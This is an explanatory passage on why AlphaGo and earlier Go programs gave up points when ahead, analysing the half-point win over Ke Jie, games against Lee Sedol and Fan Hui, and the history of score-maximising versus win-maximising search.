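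Another contributor described a more recent game in which Zen, by then as strong as a top professional, was ahead of the South Korean player Park Junghwan by about the value of komi. Zen gave up part of the lead and then misjudged some stones near the end. Different scoring rules added to its trouble, so slack play was not the only cause.

AlphaGo Master may have done something similar. Redmond said that in one game against AlphaGo Zero, Master seemed to be "closing up shop", as it had when it was winning against human professionals. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017) reports that he suspected Master had misread a life-and-death problem 60 moves long. If he was right, Master played as though it were ahead when it was not.

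The players in the forum drew different conclusions from such cases. Robert Jasiek wanted programs to play the endgame accurately so that they would have points in reserve when they hit a blind spot. Lightvector replied, in effect, that giving up points loses a game only when the program has misjudged how many it needs, so correcting that misjudgement would also prevent the loss. Improving the program's judgement was also a better use of time for programmers who wanted more wins.

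Both arguments are sound. Better judgement makes the reserve less necessary in future versions, but a program in the middle of a match cannot identify the positions it misjudges. A few spare points would help protect it against those errors with little sacrifice, yet they barely raise its estimated chance of winning when that estimate is already close to 100%.

### Playing from behind

The curve is just as flat at the bottom. With *β* at 0.6, a program that is 15.5 points behind loses almost no chance of winning if it falls 20.5 points behind. Moves that only make the loss smaller are therefore worth very little, while moves that might win the game are worth a lot, even if they usually fail.

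Suppose a program is ten points behind with *β* at 0.6. Patient play gives it about a 0.25% chance of winning. It could instead set a trap that will put it five points ahead if the opponent misses the right reply and 20 behind otherwise. If the opponent misses the reply 2% of the time, the trap gives the program a 1.9% chance of winning, nearly eight times its chance with patient play. But if the opponent is a champion who would miss it only once in 1,000 games, the trap gives less than a 0.1% chance, and patient play is better. The right choice depends on how often the opponent makes mistakes, which playouts can badly overestimate.

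Baudiš described this fault. The program is supposed to find a subtle trap, but it tends to choose the move that its random playouts misjudge most, and a human may refute that move at once. Irpan saw an extreme form when he tested a tree search on noughts and crosses. When the opponent had two ways to complete a line, the program blocked neither and made two in a row elsewhere, because its best chance was for the opponent to overlook both winning moves.

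In March 2016 observers saw something similar in AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee. *Mastering the Game of Go* (Müller, 2016) recounts that Lee took territory early and then staked the game on invading AlphaGo's centre. The invasion had nearly failed when Lee found his celebrated move 78. Redmond reviewed the position with members of the DeepMind team and became convinced that the move did not work, according to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016). It still led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake on the next move.

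AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high after its mistake at move 79 and fell only around move 87, so it did not start playing desperately at once. Between those moves, Müller writes, it needed to compromise but played as though it could keep everything, which made its position worse. It made these errors because its estimate was too high.

After move 87, AlphaGo played a series of poor moves that gave Lee a large lead, including one that Irpan, who had played only about ten games of Go, could recognise as awful. It recovered some ground in the endgame and then resigned. Irpan thought the search had fallen into a spiral in which AlphaGo tried a move that would work only if Lee blundered, Lee answered correctly, and the worse position made another such move look like the best chance. 9to5Google reported much the same explanation from Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological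 University in Singapore. Gu argued that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, AlphaGo turns to moves that reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct reply.

Other players doubted this. Some of the moves wasted threats that AlphaGo could have used in later fights, and it is hard to see how they would have improved its chances even against a copy of itself. The search also looked at the opponent's replies and should have found an obvious refutation one move away. Irpan considered the spiral the most likely explanation but expected it to remain guesswork, because each move came from a huge number of neural-network calculations that nobody could easily interpret.

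The resignation rule also suggests that bad estimates of how well the traps would work are a more likely cause of the strange moves than complete indifference to the score. If the version that played Lee kept the earlier rule of resigning below a 10% chance of winning, its estimate was still above 10% when it made those moves. At that level, the curve shows a point changing the chance of winning more than a third as much as in a level game, so AlphaGo had not reached the flat part, where losing points makes no difference to the chance of winning.

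Under the rule, AlphaGo resigned a losing game before its chances came close to zero, but when it was winning, it had to keep playing until its opponent resigned or the game ended. It could play 100 moves or more with an estimate near 100%, so it had far more opportunities to give up points when it was ahead.

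## The half-point win over Ke Jie and other games where the lead shrank

### The game of 23 May 2017

Ke Jie was 19 and had topped the world rankings since 2014 when he played AlphaGo Master in Wuzhen. He played Black in the first of their three games, and his second move was on a 3-3 point, the intersection three lines in from both edges of a corner. Human players rarely opened there but AlphaGo often did, and DeepMind's *AlphaGo's next move* describes Ke as playing the program at its own game.

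The game lasted 289 moves, and the players went on until they had filled the last neutral point, as Garlock (2017), in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*, reports. Ke had 184 points of area and AlphaGo had 177. After komi, Ke's margin was

184 − 177 − 7.5 = −0.5

One more intersection would have made it 185 to 176, and Ke would have won by 1.5.

Ke would also have lost under Japanese rules, which count territory and set komi at 6.5 points. He was Black and made the last of the 289 moves, so if neither player passed before the end, he had played one more stone than AlphaGo. By the formula in the first section, his lead before komi was then six points of territory, compared with seven of area, and he would have lost by the same half point.

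According to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017), AlphaGo used 1 hour and 29 minutes of its three hours, while Ke had 13 minutes left. Time pressure therefore cannot explain any points that AlphaGo lost late in the game.

### How far ahead AlphaGo had been

People who watched the game disagreed about how close it was. Sixth Tone reported that neither side had a visible advantage when the players stopped placing stones, but stronger players had seen one much earlier. Michael Redmond, who commentated in English, thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on, and Anders Kierulf, who programmed the Go software SmartGo, tweeted that Ke never seemed to have a real chance. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo AI narrowly beats the world’s top human Go player* (2017) says AlphaGo had a significant lead for most of the game. New Atlas reported that AlphaGo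 took an early lead but the game stayed close.

These accounts are compatible because a three-point lead, though small, can be practically impossible to overturn late in the game.

The claim that AlphaGo gave back part of its lead comes from observers such as Uberdude, a strong British amateur. He wrote in *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion* that the program had been further ahead and then played a "soft/safe endgame", but he did not say how far ahead it had been or which moves were soft. The shrinking lead is an observer's estimate, unlike the final margin, which is exact.

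Another contributor to the same discussion had watched a video stream showing the estimates of DeepZenGo, a Japanese program. It put AlphaGo ahead from the beginning, with a winning chance above 80% in the middle game and close to 100% in the endgame. This is good evidence that AlphaGo was winning for a long time, but the percentages are hard to convert into a lead in points. On the curve in the previous section, an 80% chance corresponds to a lead of about 5.5 points if *β* is 0.25, but only 2.3 points if *β* is 0.6. The endgame figure is even less useful, because by then even a small lead gives a chance close to 100%. DeepZenGo's estimate was rising during the endgame, while AlphaGo was, by Uberdude's account, playing softly.

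Ke's decision to play on also gives some indication of how far behind he was. Fan Hui and Lee Sedol had resigned games when they were more than 20 and more than ten points behind, respectively, so AlphaGo's lead late in this game was probably smaller than that. But this was the first game of a match that Go players around the world were watching, so Ke may have played on for longer than he usually would.

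To measure the points lost, an analyst would need a program that estimates the score as well as the winner, such as the later open-source program KataGo. The analyst would run it on the positions before and after each of AlphaGo's moves, with the same rules and komi. A slack move would show up as a clear drop in the estimated lead with hardly any drop in the chance of winning. If the chance of winning rose while the lead fell, AlphaGo may have given up points for safety.

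### Trades that looked like gifts

Some of what AlphaGo let Ke have was not a loss. Uberdude felt that for much of the game AlphaGo was giving Ke what he wanted, including two trades on the left side and a cut in the top right, because the result would still be good enough to win.

One exchange on the lower side shows how misleading this impression can be. At move 69, Ke attached a stone to one of White's. He got the flexible position he seemed to want inside White's area, but he lost two stones. Redmond at first underestimated how much those stones mattered, and Uberdude concluded that the exchange was unsatisfactory for Ke. A viewer who noticed only what Ke gained would have counted the exchange as a concession by AlphaGo, though AlphaGo had probably come out ahead.

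The second game, two days later, was closer. According to Uberdude, Hassabis said AlphaGo had rated it even for the first 50 moves and very close for the next 50. AlphaGo played more aggressively, and Uberdude thought it had to. That fits a program that doesn't give up points in a close game, though Ke had also set out to create a complicated fight.

Near the end of that game, with a winning position, AlphaGo gave up a stone in the top left and used the exchange to settle its weak stones on the left side. Ke resigned immediately. AlphaGo may have gained this safety without giving up any points, since in the continuation that Uberdude sketched, it also captures a white stone for a good profit.

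### What Hassabis said afterwards

At the press conference after the first game, Hassabis called half a point "the closest margin possible", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*. He attributed the margin to the program's objective, described in the previous section. According to VentureBeat, he added that AlphaGo always picks "the most certain path to victory" it can find.

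That addition holds only when the search can distinguish which path is more certain, and in a saturated position it often can't. Hassabis was describing the program in general, not claiming that any particular move had made the win safer.

New Atlas goes further, attributing to AlphaGo's creators the view that the program will sometimes let itself lose points if that will help it later on. This reasonably describes a middle-game sacrifice, but it does not explain a point lost in the last few moves, when little of the game remains. The article then gives a comment from Ke, who was shocked by a move that he said would never happen between humans. His comment is not evidence that AlphaGo was wasting points, because a move can be shocking without giving any up.

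### The games against Fan Hui

Before Wuzhen, AlphaGo had played only one formal match game that ended with the score being counted. On 5 October 2015 it played White against Fan Hui and won by 2.5 points after 272 moves. With a komi of 7.5 and no odd seki, Fan had 183 points of area to AlphaGo's 178, and would have won with two more.

This result is much weaker evidence of the habit than the half-point win, though people sometimes cite it as a second example. The margin is exact, but it does not show that AlphaGo had ever led by more. The 2015 program was also only somewhat stronger than Fan, who won two of the five faster, informal games they played that week, so a narrow win needs no special explanation.

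The second formal game has a better possible example of AlphaGo giving up points. At move 135 AlphaGo, playing Black, could have captured White's stones in the lower-left corner. It played elsewhere, which commentators have suggested was the safer way to win. If they are right, AlphaGo gave up a large local gain for safety. But their claim is about a single move, and no count or win probability supports it. There is also no final score, because Fan resigned at move 183.

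### The online games

The boldest version of the claim is about the 60 online games that AlphaGo Master won around New Year 2017. In *lets review master* (dhu163, 2017), a British amateur reviewing the games one by one wrote that Master "happily gives up 20 points in the end and still wins", but he did not name a game or show a count.

The scores make it hard to believe that Master generally gave up 20 points in the endgame. In the 14 games that reached a score, it won by between 0.5 and 7.5 points. If it had given up 20 points in the endgame of one of them, it must have been between 20.5 and 27.5 points ahead, and a professional that far behind would normally have resigned. In a fast game a player has little time to count and might play on by mistake, but this is unlikely to have happened often. Master could have lost 20 points in some of the games that ended by resignation, but those games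 have no final score to check the claim against.

dhu163 suspected that the lost points were a sign of real weakness in the endgame. He thought the networks might struggle there, especially with ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. Many professionals apparently believed at the time that one of the best humans could give Master a good game by taking Black without paying komi. But dhu163 doubted it, because he expected the program to show more strength under more pressure. That is also what the saturation explanation predicts, because without komi Master would start well behind.

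DeepMind later published AlphaGo's estimates for the openings of these games. The same discussion goes through Master's second game, in which the estimated chance of winning for its opponent, Zhang Ziliang, fell from 47.1% after the first move to 38% by move 18. Master could evidently get ahead very early against a professional, which left it a long time to lose points harmlessly. The published estimates stop at about move 30, long before the endgame.

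Antti Törmänen, a Finnish professional, wrote the fullest account of these games in English. His book *Invisible* (2017) has commentaries on 73 games, which Nordic Go Dojo's *Books by Antti* lists as including the match with Lee, all 60 online games and the games in Wuzhen. Its examples are useful for finding moves to look at, but less so for measuring what they cost. Robert Jasiek, in a review of *Invisible*, praised most of the variations and criticised the judgements of who was ahead. Many were rough or rounded to multiples of ten, and some counted only territory. He accepted only some of the endgame counts by the book's other professional commentators. (Jasiek cares more than most players about exact endgames, as his part in the debate in the previous section shows.)

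The rounding matters because an estimate rounded to the nearest ten can be wrong by five points, which is more than Master's winning margin in ten of the 14 scored games.

AlphaGo played a plainer example of a slack move in the exhibition game against five professionals in Wuzhen. It gave away points, and the archive *AlphaGo* mentions nothing it gained in return. The archive captions a picture of the reaction "facepalm", but doesn't say how many points AlphaGo lost. The players never counted the score because the team of professionals resigned after 254 moves.

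### The games AlphaGo played against itself

Self-play avoids the difficulty of unequal strength, but it adds another difficulty because when one side gives up points, the other has often just made a mistake of its own.

The 50 self-play games that DeepMind published in May 2017 have no final scores, but their lengths suggest that some were close. In the archive's list, 14 went past move 300 and the longest reached move 346, while the half-point game against Ke lasted 289 moves. Very little is usually left to play for after 300 moves, so the losing side in those long games was probably resigning when it would have lost by a few points. This fits Redmond's observation about dwindling leads.

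A few other self-play games have scores. White won one by 2.5 points in February 2016. Of five games that the archive dates to July 2017, two were decided by counting. Black won one by 1.5 points after 303 moves, and White won the other by 0.5 after 313. Those are the smallest ordinary winning margins for each colour. A leader that gives up every point it can spare would be expected to win by such margins, but two equal players can also produce a close result by playing well.

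Fan's commentary on one of the 2016 games shows how easily a useful move can look like a wasted one. At move 136, White bent a stone around one of Black's and seemed to give away points for nothing. Fan studied the position with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang for several hours before they understood it. Without the exchange, Black would have had a better reply later in the fight for the centre and ended up with more points.

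AlphaGo's estimates support their reading. Fan gives Black's win probability as 53% after move 133. White's probability rose to 65% shortly after move 142, once White had connected its stones across the centre, and reached 80% by move 168. Both sides seemed to have overlooked White's move until White played it.

Later in the same game, Black made a move that Fan called an absolute loss and attributed to desperation. Black was behind by then, so this was not a slack move either. White's move 126, discussed in the previous section, was a mistake by a player who was slightly behind. So none of the three moves in this game that lost points, or seemed to, was a case of the leader giving up points it could spare.

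The largest figure for any of these games is the 20 points that White gave away in the tenth of the 50, described in the previous section. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 10 (Part 2)* (2017) takes the number from Redmond, who estimated it by eye and called the exchange an unexpected trade. White won when Black resigned at move 266. White may have been lucky, or may have got more from the trade than Redmond could see, but the game is a poor example of slack play in either case because the trade reopened it.

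### Why half a point was not a target

AlphaGo's reward was the same for a small win as for a large one, so it had no reason to calculate exactly how many points it needed to beat Ke and stop there.

A program that aimed to win by half a point would make different choices from AlphaGo. Suppose one move gives a 99% chance of winning, usually by 20 points, and another gives a 95% chance, usually by half a point. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1, the first is worth 0.98 and the second 0.9, so AlphaGo should play the first. A program aiming for a narrow win might play the second, even though losing one more intersection would turn a half-point win into a loss.

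The online scores show no sign of such an aim:

| Master's margin | Games | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Park Junghwan, Mi Yuting |
| 1.5 | 3 | Jiang Weijie, Park Junghwan, Chen Yaoye |
| 2.5 | 3 | Meng Tailing, An Sungjoon, Gu Li |
| 4.5 | 2 | Meng Tailing, Chen Yaoye |
| 5.5 | 3 | Ke Jie, Park Junghwan, Chen Yaoye |
| 7.5 | 1 | Nie Weiping |

Some of the names are the archive's best guesses at who was using an account. Only two of the 14 margins are half a point. Master beat Park by 5.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points, and it had beaten Ke by 5.5 points five months before Wuzhen. In the third game in Wuzhen, one of Ke's weak groups died after a trade and he resigned. It would be odd for AlphaGo to kill a group if it were pursuing a narrow win.

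Half-point wins can still be common even if AlphaGo has no preference for them. Suppose White leads by 6.5 points with ten moves left, and each move has a 30% chance of giving up two points unless that would lose the game. These numbers are invented, but the rule is a simple version of how saturation affects play near the end. After three such moves the lead is half a point, and White gives up nothing more. White will win by half a point in 62% of these games, by 2.5 points in 23% and by more in the remaining 15%.

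If White starts with a lead of 16.5 points instead, it finishes about 10.5 points ahead on average and wins by half a point only about once in 600 games. A program aiming for half a point would deliberately give up the other ten points as well. The final score of Ke's first game therefore fits both a modest lead that AlphaGo carelessly reduced and a game that was close all along.

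## How professionals and reporters read the lost points and small margins

People watching AlphaGo could see the points it lost but not its estimated chance of winning, so they judged it as they would a human. Strong players take the points available, but AlphaGo was giving some up. It therefore seemed to have a weakness, or its games seemed closer than the results suggested.

### Why the inference works for humans

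This reasoning is usually sound in games between humans. Nobody can calculate the chance of winning from a full board, so people count points instead. As Mike Novack pointed out in the discussion with Spight, the move with the best chance of winning is usually also the one that keeps the most points. A player who loses two points in a simple endgame has probably miscounted, and may well miscount again when it matters.

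Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang studied one of AlphaGo's self-play games together. Gu and Zhou told Fan that professionals often feel sure of a huge advantage, play a few soft moves (moves that demand too little of the opponent) and then find themselves behind.

Some invented numbers show where the reasoning breaks down. Suppose a commentator thinks a player is equally likely to be a master or a middling professional. Masters give up two points for nothing in 5% of their endgames, and middling professionals do so in 50%. After seeing it happen once, the commentator should lower the chance that this player is a master from 50% to

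0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 9%.

If the player is instead a program, and even a master-strength program gives up two points in half of the endgames it is winning, the same observation leaves the chance at 50%.

Small margins mislead in the same way, because a half-point result is evidence of a close game only if both players fought for every point.

### The group that died in game five

The fifth game against Lee Sedol, on 15 March 2016, gave observers good reason to suspect a weakness. Lee had won the fourth game as White and asked to play Black in the fifth to show that he could win with either colour. Fan writes in *Game 5* that AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 56% after move 26.

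A fight then began in one corner. Lee tried to capture all of AlphaGo's stones there, but his own position had weaknesses, and by move 57 many live commentators had found a problem for him. Fan thought the game would be over if AlphaGo's stones got out. AlphaGo could have played a severe connecting move, but it exchanged move 58 for Lee's move 59 instead, and its group died.

AlphaGo had collapsed in the fourth game two days earlier, so its mistake in the fifth looked like another blunder. Michael Redmond compared the two mistakes in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), although he named move 48, which came earlier in the same fight. According to the British Go Association, he thought the mistake had probably lost AlphaGo only about five points and was not fatal. Gwak (2016) wrote in *Match of the Century, Sedol Lee vs AlphaGo* that the mistake gave Lee an early advantage for the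 first time in the match.

Fan checked move 58 against AlphaGo's data and found that the win probability had barely changed. He still called the move foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. He thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game, but he did not think it had fallen behind.

The dead stones also proved useful. At move 60 AlphaGo began an operation in another corner that would have failed earlier, but now Lee's refutation would have let AlphaGo revive the dead stones. By move 68 AlphaGo had shut Lee into that corner, made a large profit and built a strong wall facing the centre.

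| After move | What had happened | AlphaGo's win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | AlphaGo protected a corner | 56% |
| 58 | AlphaGo's exchange killed its own group | barely changed |
| 68 | AlphaGo shut Lee into another corner | above 70% |
| 80 | Lee had backed away from the centre | 76% |
| 90 | Lee's attempt to reduce AlphaGo's area had backfired | 84% |
| 106 | AlphaGo protected a corner | 86% |
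| 144 | The endgame was about to begin | 92% |

Many people described the game as a comeback, although these figures do not look like one. The British Go Association's report put Lee slightly ahead well into the middle game. Hassabis said at the press conference that, according to the commentators, AlphaGo had made an early mistake and "managed to catch up". Google's post called the game close until the very end, which was true of the score but not of Lee's chances of winning.

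Saturation cannot explain move 58, because the curve is steep near a win probability of 56%. Even if *β* was only 0.1, which would mean a very unsettled game, a plain loss of five points would have cut that probability to about 44%. AlphaGo evidently did not count the dead group as a plain loss.

Fan thinks the points AlphaGo seemed to give away in the corner affected Lee's play. At move 79 Lee had a group in danger inside AlphaGo's area. He could extend into the centre, which was risky, or make the group safer at the edge. Fan believed Lee would have extended in nine games out of ten, and AlphaGo also rated the extension higher, but Lee chose the safer move. Fan's main explanation is that the unexpected gain had made Lee feel he was ahead and so had less reason to take risks, although AlphaGo's win probability was already above 70%.

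This is Fan's reading of Lee's state of mind, not Lee's own account. Fan also mentions AlphaGo's unnervingly steady play and its two attacking moves just before move 79, which he thought would have taken a human immense courage. The move may also have hurt Lee less than the story suggests. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose from above 70% to 76% over the 12 moves that included it, then by another eight percentage points over the next ten.

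### Telling slack from error

To tell a slack move from an error, an analyst can compare estimated chances of winning:

cost of a move = *p*(best available move) − *p*(move played)

Here *p* is the chance of winning after each move. A move that loses points is slack if it leaves *p* almost unchanged, and an error if it lowers *p* by several percentage points.

For move 58, Fan instead compared AlphaGo's estimates from before and after the move, which is a weaker check. Before AlphaGo moves, its estimate depends mostly on the move it is about to choose, so playing that move rarely changes the estimate much. The estimate would have stayed level even if the search had underestimated the connecting move, and Fan gives no win probability for that move. His figures are good evidence that move 58 did not leave AlphaGo in trouble, but they do not show that it was as good as connecting.

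Both versions of the test also fail when the program's estimate of the position is wrong, as it was when AlphaGo made its fatal mistake at move 79 of game four. Hassabis says in NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) that the value network's output was about 70% at that point, so anyone who applied the test at move 80 would have concluded that the mistake was harmless.

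AlphaGo's estimated win probability at first looked much the same after its mistake in game four as after its group died in game five. Within ten moves, the estimate had collapsed in game four and risen in game five. Later estimates can therefore help in judging a move, although they also reflect the opponent's mistakes. Checking the move with a different and stronger program helps more, because that program is less likely to have the same blind spot.

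### Other moves that looked like losses

Professionals had already puzzled over a soft move in the first game against Lee. At move 80, AlphaGo ignored Lee's approach to its lower-left corner and defended quietly elsewhere. Gwak called the move "loose" because it let Lee take a large area in the corner. O Meien, a professional based in Japan who had won several major titles, was in Seoul for the match and later discussed the move in a book. Fairbairn reports in *O Meien on AlphaGo* that O thought virtually no human would play it. O called it a "repair" move because it fixed a weakness that did not yet seem urgent.

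O then found in AlphaGo's log that the program had been analyzing the invasion it played at move 102 since much earlier in the game. Gwak credits that invasion with winning AlphaGo the right side. The repair may also have been more urgent than O believed. He had reasoned that Lee would have exploited the weakness at once if he could. In the same discussion, Spight reported that Elf, a later Go program, recommended that Lee do so. Move 80 looks more like a sacrifice than a slack move, because AlphaGo got something back for the corner.

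Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe an even uglier sequence, in which AlphaGo placed six stones in a row on the second line from the edge. This earned it four points and made White, its opponent, strong on the outside. According to a Go proverb, there is only defeat on the second line, and Baker and Fan thought most players would reject the idea instantly. But the stones separated two White groups, and AlphaGo slowly wore down White's outside strength until it had a winning advantage.

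AlphaGo's soft play also led Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional, to predict wrongly that it would not beat Lee. After the games against Fan Hui, Kim said AlphaGo had played gently and rather slowly and did not seem to understand the value of sente. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo "plays just like a human," says top ranked Go player* (2016) quotes him as saying of a win over Lee, "it's not going to happen." Kim may have been right about the version he saw. He said it would have to improve significantly by March, and it improved by about 600 Elo points.

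Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* recounts that after the first game in Seoul, Redmond wondered whether AlphaGo had become stronger or had changed its style to match its opponent. It had certainly become stronger. But a program that plays less aggressively only when it is well ahead will also look more aggressive against a better opponent, even if its style hasn't changed.

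### How reporters described the half point

Some people at the matches knew AlphaGo's estimates. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes watching the first game against Lee in a room with Hassabis and Silver. About three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone around and the Google executives smiled. Near the end, Redmond told the audience the game was still very close, while Hassabis frowned and shook his head. Lee resigned soon afterwards.

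Most reporters had only the score to judge by when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point the following year. KPBS's *'Like A God,' Google A.I. Beats Human Champ Of Notoriously Complex 'Go'* described a win "by just a fraction of a point". The Next Web (2017) called the margin "measly" but AlphaGo's play dominant. The Outline considered the game "technically rather close" and partly credited Ke's careful study of AlphaGo's earlier moves. Ke had copied some of those moves, but the score alone cannot show that this brought him closer to winning.

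The headline of VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) mistakes the small margin for a narrow win, but also gives the real reason for it. The article points out that every game against Lee had ended by resignation, so the public had not yet seen how AlphaGo's indifference to the margin could affect a final score. Tom's Hardware's *Ke Jie 'Pushed AlphaGo Right To The Limit' In Second Match* draws the most careful conclusion. It calls the first win narrow, but adds that it is hard to tell how close a program is to its limits when it aims only to win.

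Although Ke lost the first game narrowly, he said afterward that the program had still been quite humanlike the year before but was now "like a god of Go".

Ke felt much closer to winning in the second game, which he lost by resignation. He said that in the middle of the game he thought he was very close, but that AlphaGo might not have agreed (DeepMind, 2017). Its estimate supported him. Silver said that, if anything, AlphaGo had rated Ke's position slightly better after the opening, and that it had predicted its own win only towards the end. In the first game, strong observers had thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. That game was therefore probably less close than the second, even though Ke lost it by the smallest possible margin.

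### Lee Changho's narrow wins

Go players had met this problem before with a human. Lee Changho of South Korea, the dominant player of the 1990s, was famous for winning by half a point. In January 1989, aged 13, he beat his teacher, Cho Hunhyun, by that margin in a title match. The following year he took the title from Cho, winning the deciding game by half a point. Go Magic's *Lee Changho* counts 20 half-point wins over Cho, but we cannot tell how unusual that is without knowing how many games they played. Cho wrote that he and many others were tempted to take risks for a possible landslide, while Lee worked out and took the safest route to a win, however small the margin.

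Ryu writes in *Lee Changho's Half-Point Games as the "Divine Calculator"* that a half-point game usually means either player could have won, but not when Lee Changho was playing. Once Lee judged that he was winning, he played even more solidly. His opponents saw him yield again and again, felt the game turning their way, and lost. Fan describes much the same thing happening to Lee Sedol at move 79.

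Gwak quotes Lee Changho himself as saying that AlphaGo's style "highly resembles mine", and that when he is confident of the large areas, he lets opponents kill his minor stones as much as they like. Fan also called AlphaGo "a new Lee Changho" in a talk at the 2016 European Go Congress, but Koshkina (2016), in *Fan Hui 2P*, reports that he was comparing their lack of emotion, not their margins.

The comparison with Lee Changho suits AlphaGo's middle-game moves better than its late ones. He gave up points to make a win more secure, and he could count well enough to know how many he could lose and still win. Many of the points AlphaGo lost in the last stage of a game apparently did not make its win any more secure.

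Lee Sedol eventually displaced Lee Changho at the top, so he especially should have known not to trust an opponent's generosity. That counts a little against Fan's explanation of move 79. But AlphaGo had blundered badly in the previous game, which gave Lee a new reason to believe that the dead group was a real mistake.

### Whether the endgame was really weak

Some players thought commentators had become too willing to excuse AlphaGo. Spight objected to the assumption that its silly-looking endgame moves must be optimal. He argued that a program's win probability depends on how the program simulates play and what its networks have learned. Because the probability is not an objective fact about the position, a move can maximise it and still be wrong.

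Spight suspected that Go programs judged positions less accurately after 200 moves than after 100, and that late in the game they underestimated the leader's chances. He suggested checking this by running programs on professional games and comparing their estimates with the results. If a program gives the leaders a 90% chance but they win 97 games in 100, someone who bets £9 to win £1 on each leader will make about 70p a game. Spight was guessing when he said such a gambler would "clean up".

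Some evidence suggests that AlphaGo could play the endgame well when it needed to. In the self-play game that Fan studied with Gu and Zhou, AlphaGo predicted a 69-move sequence leading to a narrow win for White. The three professionals found every move reasonable, and Fan called the sequence nearly optimal. Spight also accepted that a strong program can read the last few moves through to the end.

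A weakness would therefore be easiest to miss in the early endgame, when too many moves remain for the search to read them all but the leader's estimated chance of winning is already very high. The test for slack moves is of little use there, since almost no move appears to lower that estimate. The margins do not help either, because a ten-point lead can shrink to a half-point win whether the program cannot find the best endgame moves or its objective does not reward finding them.

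An exact solver can tell them apart, at least in some positions. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compared KataGo's choices with perfect play on endgame puzzles built so that a solver can find the exact score and every optimal move. This method does not rely on the program's own evaluation of its moves, but it requires access to the program, and DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

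## What happens when a program pursues points instead of wins

One way to stop a program from playing slack moves is to have it maximise its margin. Many early Go programs did this, and a choice between two moves shows the trouble with it. Move A wins by half a point nine times in ten and otherwise loses by half a point. Move B wins by 30.5 points four times in ten and otherwise loses by 5.5. (The numbers are invented and assume territory scoring, where the margin can change by a single point.) The average margins are

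A: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4

B: 0.4 × 30.5 − 0.6 × 5.5 = +8.9

A program that averages scores picks B and loses six games in ten. AlphaGo would pick A, because on its scale from −1 to +1, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth −0.2. The program that averages scores would still pick B if B's wins were by only ten points.

Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, remarked that programs that maximise territory would be choosing correctly if the players were betting a dollar a point. In a tournament, only the win counts. Chen's own program, Go Intellect, once led a tournament game by about 20 points and needed one more move to make a large group safe. It went after extra territory instead, the group died, and the program lost the game.

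### Why points and wins can conflict at all

Go has no dice or hidden cards, so a program that always found the move securing the largest margin would win whenever a win was possible. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) starts from the puzzle that Go programmers nevertheless widely believed that training a program on the score "does not work".

They explain that when a program cannot read a position to the end, it is in much the same situation as a player facing chance. A perfect player would know whether move B leads to the 30.5-point win or the 5.5-point loss, but a real program has to weigh the two possibilities, and its choice depends on whether it weighs them by points or by wins.

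The two methods also treat uncertainty differently. Suppose the final score follows a bell curve around the expected lead:

| Expected lead | Standard deviation of the score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points ahead | 10 | 69% |
| 5 points ahead | 20 | 60% |
| 5 points behind | 10 | 31% |
| 5 points behind | 20 | 40% |

A program that maximises its chance of winning tends to play safe when ahead and gamble when behind, as AlphaGo did. A program that maximises its average score rates a calm game and a wild one equally if their averages are the same, so it will not give up even one point to settle a dangerous fight. Pasqualini and colleagues derived the same pattern for games of chance in general, then checked it in an AlphaZero-type program with help from a human expert.

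### The argument over averages, 2003 to 2007

The first Monte Carlo Go program, Bernd Brügmann's Gobble of 1993, played many nearly random games and averaged their scores. Ten years later, in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*, Bouzy and Helmstetter described two successors, Olga and Oleg. Both were also designed only to maximise their score, and they played no more cautiously when ahead.

Bouzy and Helmstetter judged their experiments by points too. They ran 100-game matches between versions of a program and reported the average margin, which they considered more significant than the percentage of wins. This was practical because the margin of a single game varied by roughly 15 points, so 100 games were enough to estimate the average to within about 1.5 points. But this measure can hide the fault that averaging causes, since a program that always faced the choice above and always picked B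 would average 8.9 points ahead per game while losing most of its games.

By 2006 averaging was the standard method. In *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go*, Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues describe the basic model as picking the move with the highest average final score. They tested how much it improved with more computing power, using up to 2.56 million random games per move. The gains shrank as the number of games grew, and in their improved versions a program with four times as many random games as its opponent eventually won only about 55% of the time. They did not test counting wins, but extra random games could not have fixed the problem with B, because they only make the average more precise and B's average really is higher.

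Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone, an early example of Monte Carlo tree search, also began by averaging the scores of simulated games. Coulom writes in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that "the value of a simulation is the score of the game". Averaging was evidently good enough for a leading program of the time. This version won a 9×9 tournament against eight other programs and took 61% of its games against Indigo, an established Monte Carlo program. It won at most 36% of its games against GNU Go, a conventional program, but Coulom traced most of those losses to long tactical sequences that Crazy Stone missed.

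Some programmers were already counting wins instead of averaging scores. In a footnote to *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go*, Chaslot, Saito and colleagues mention the disagreement and say that many factors seem to affect the choice. They report that averaging made their own program, Mango, stronger, but give no figures. Later in the paper, they argue that a winning program does not need to calculate its margin and should mainly avoid mistakes. They propose that it examine the opponent's dangerous replies more often when it is ahead, which would have made a score-averaging program somewhat more cautious.

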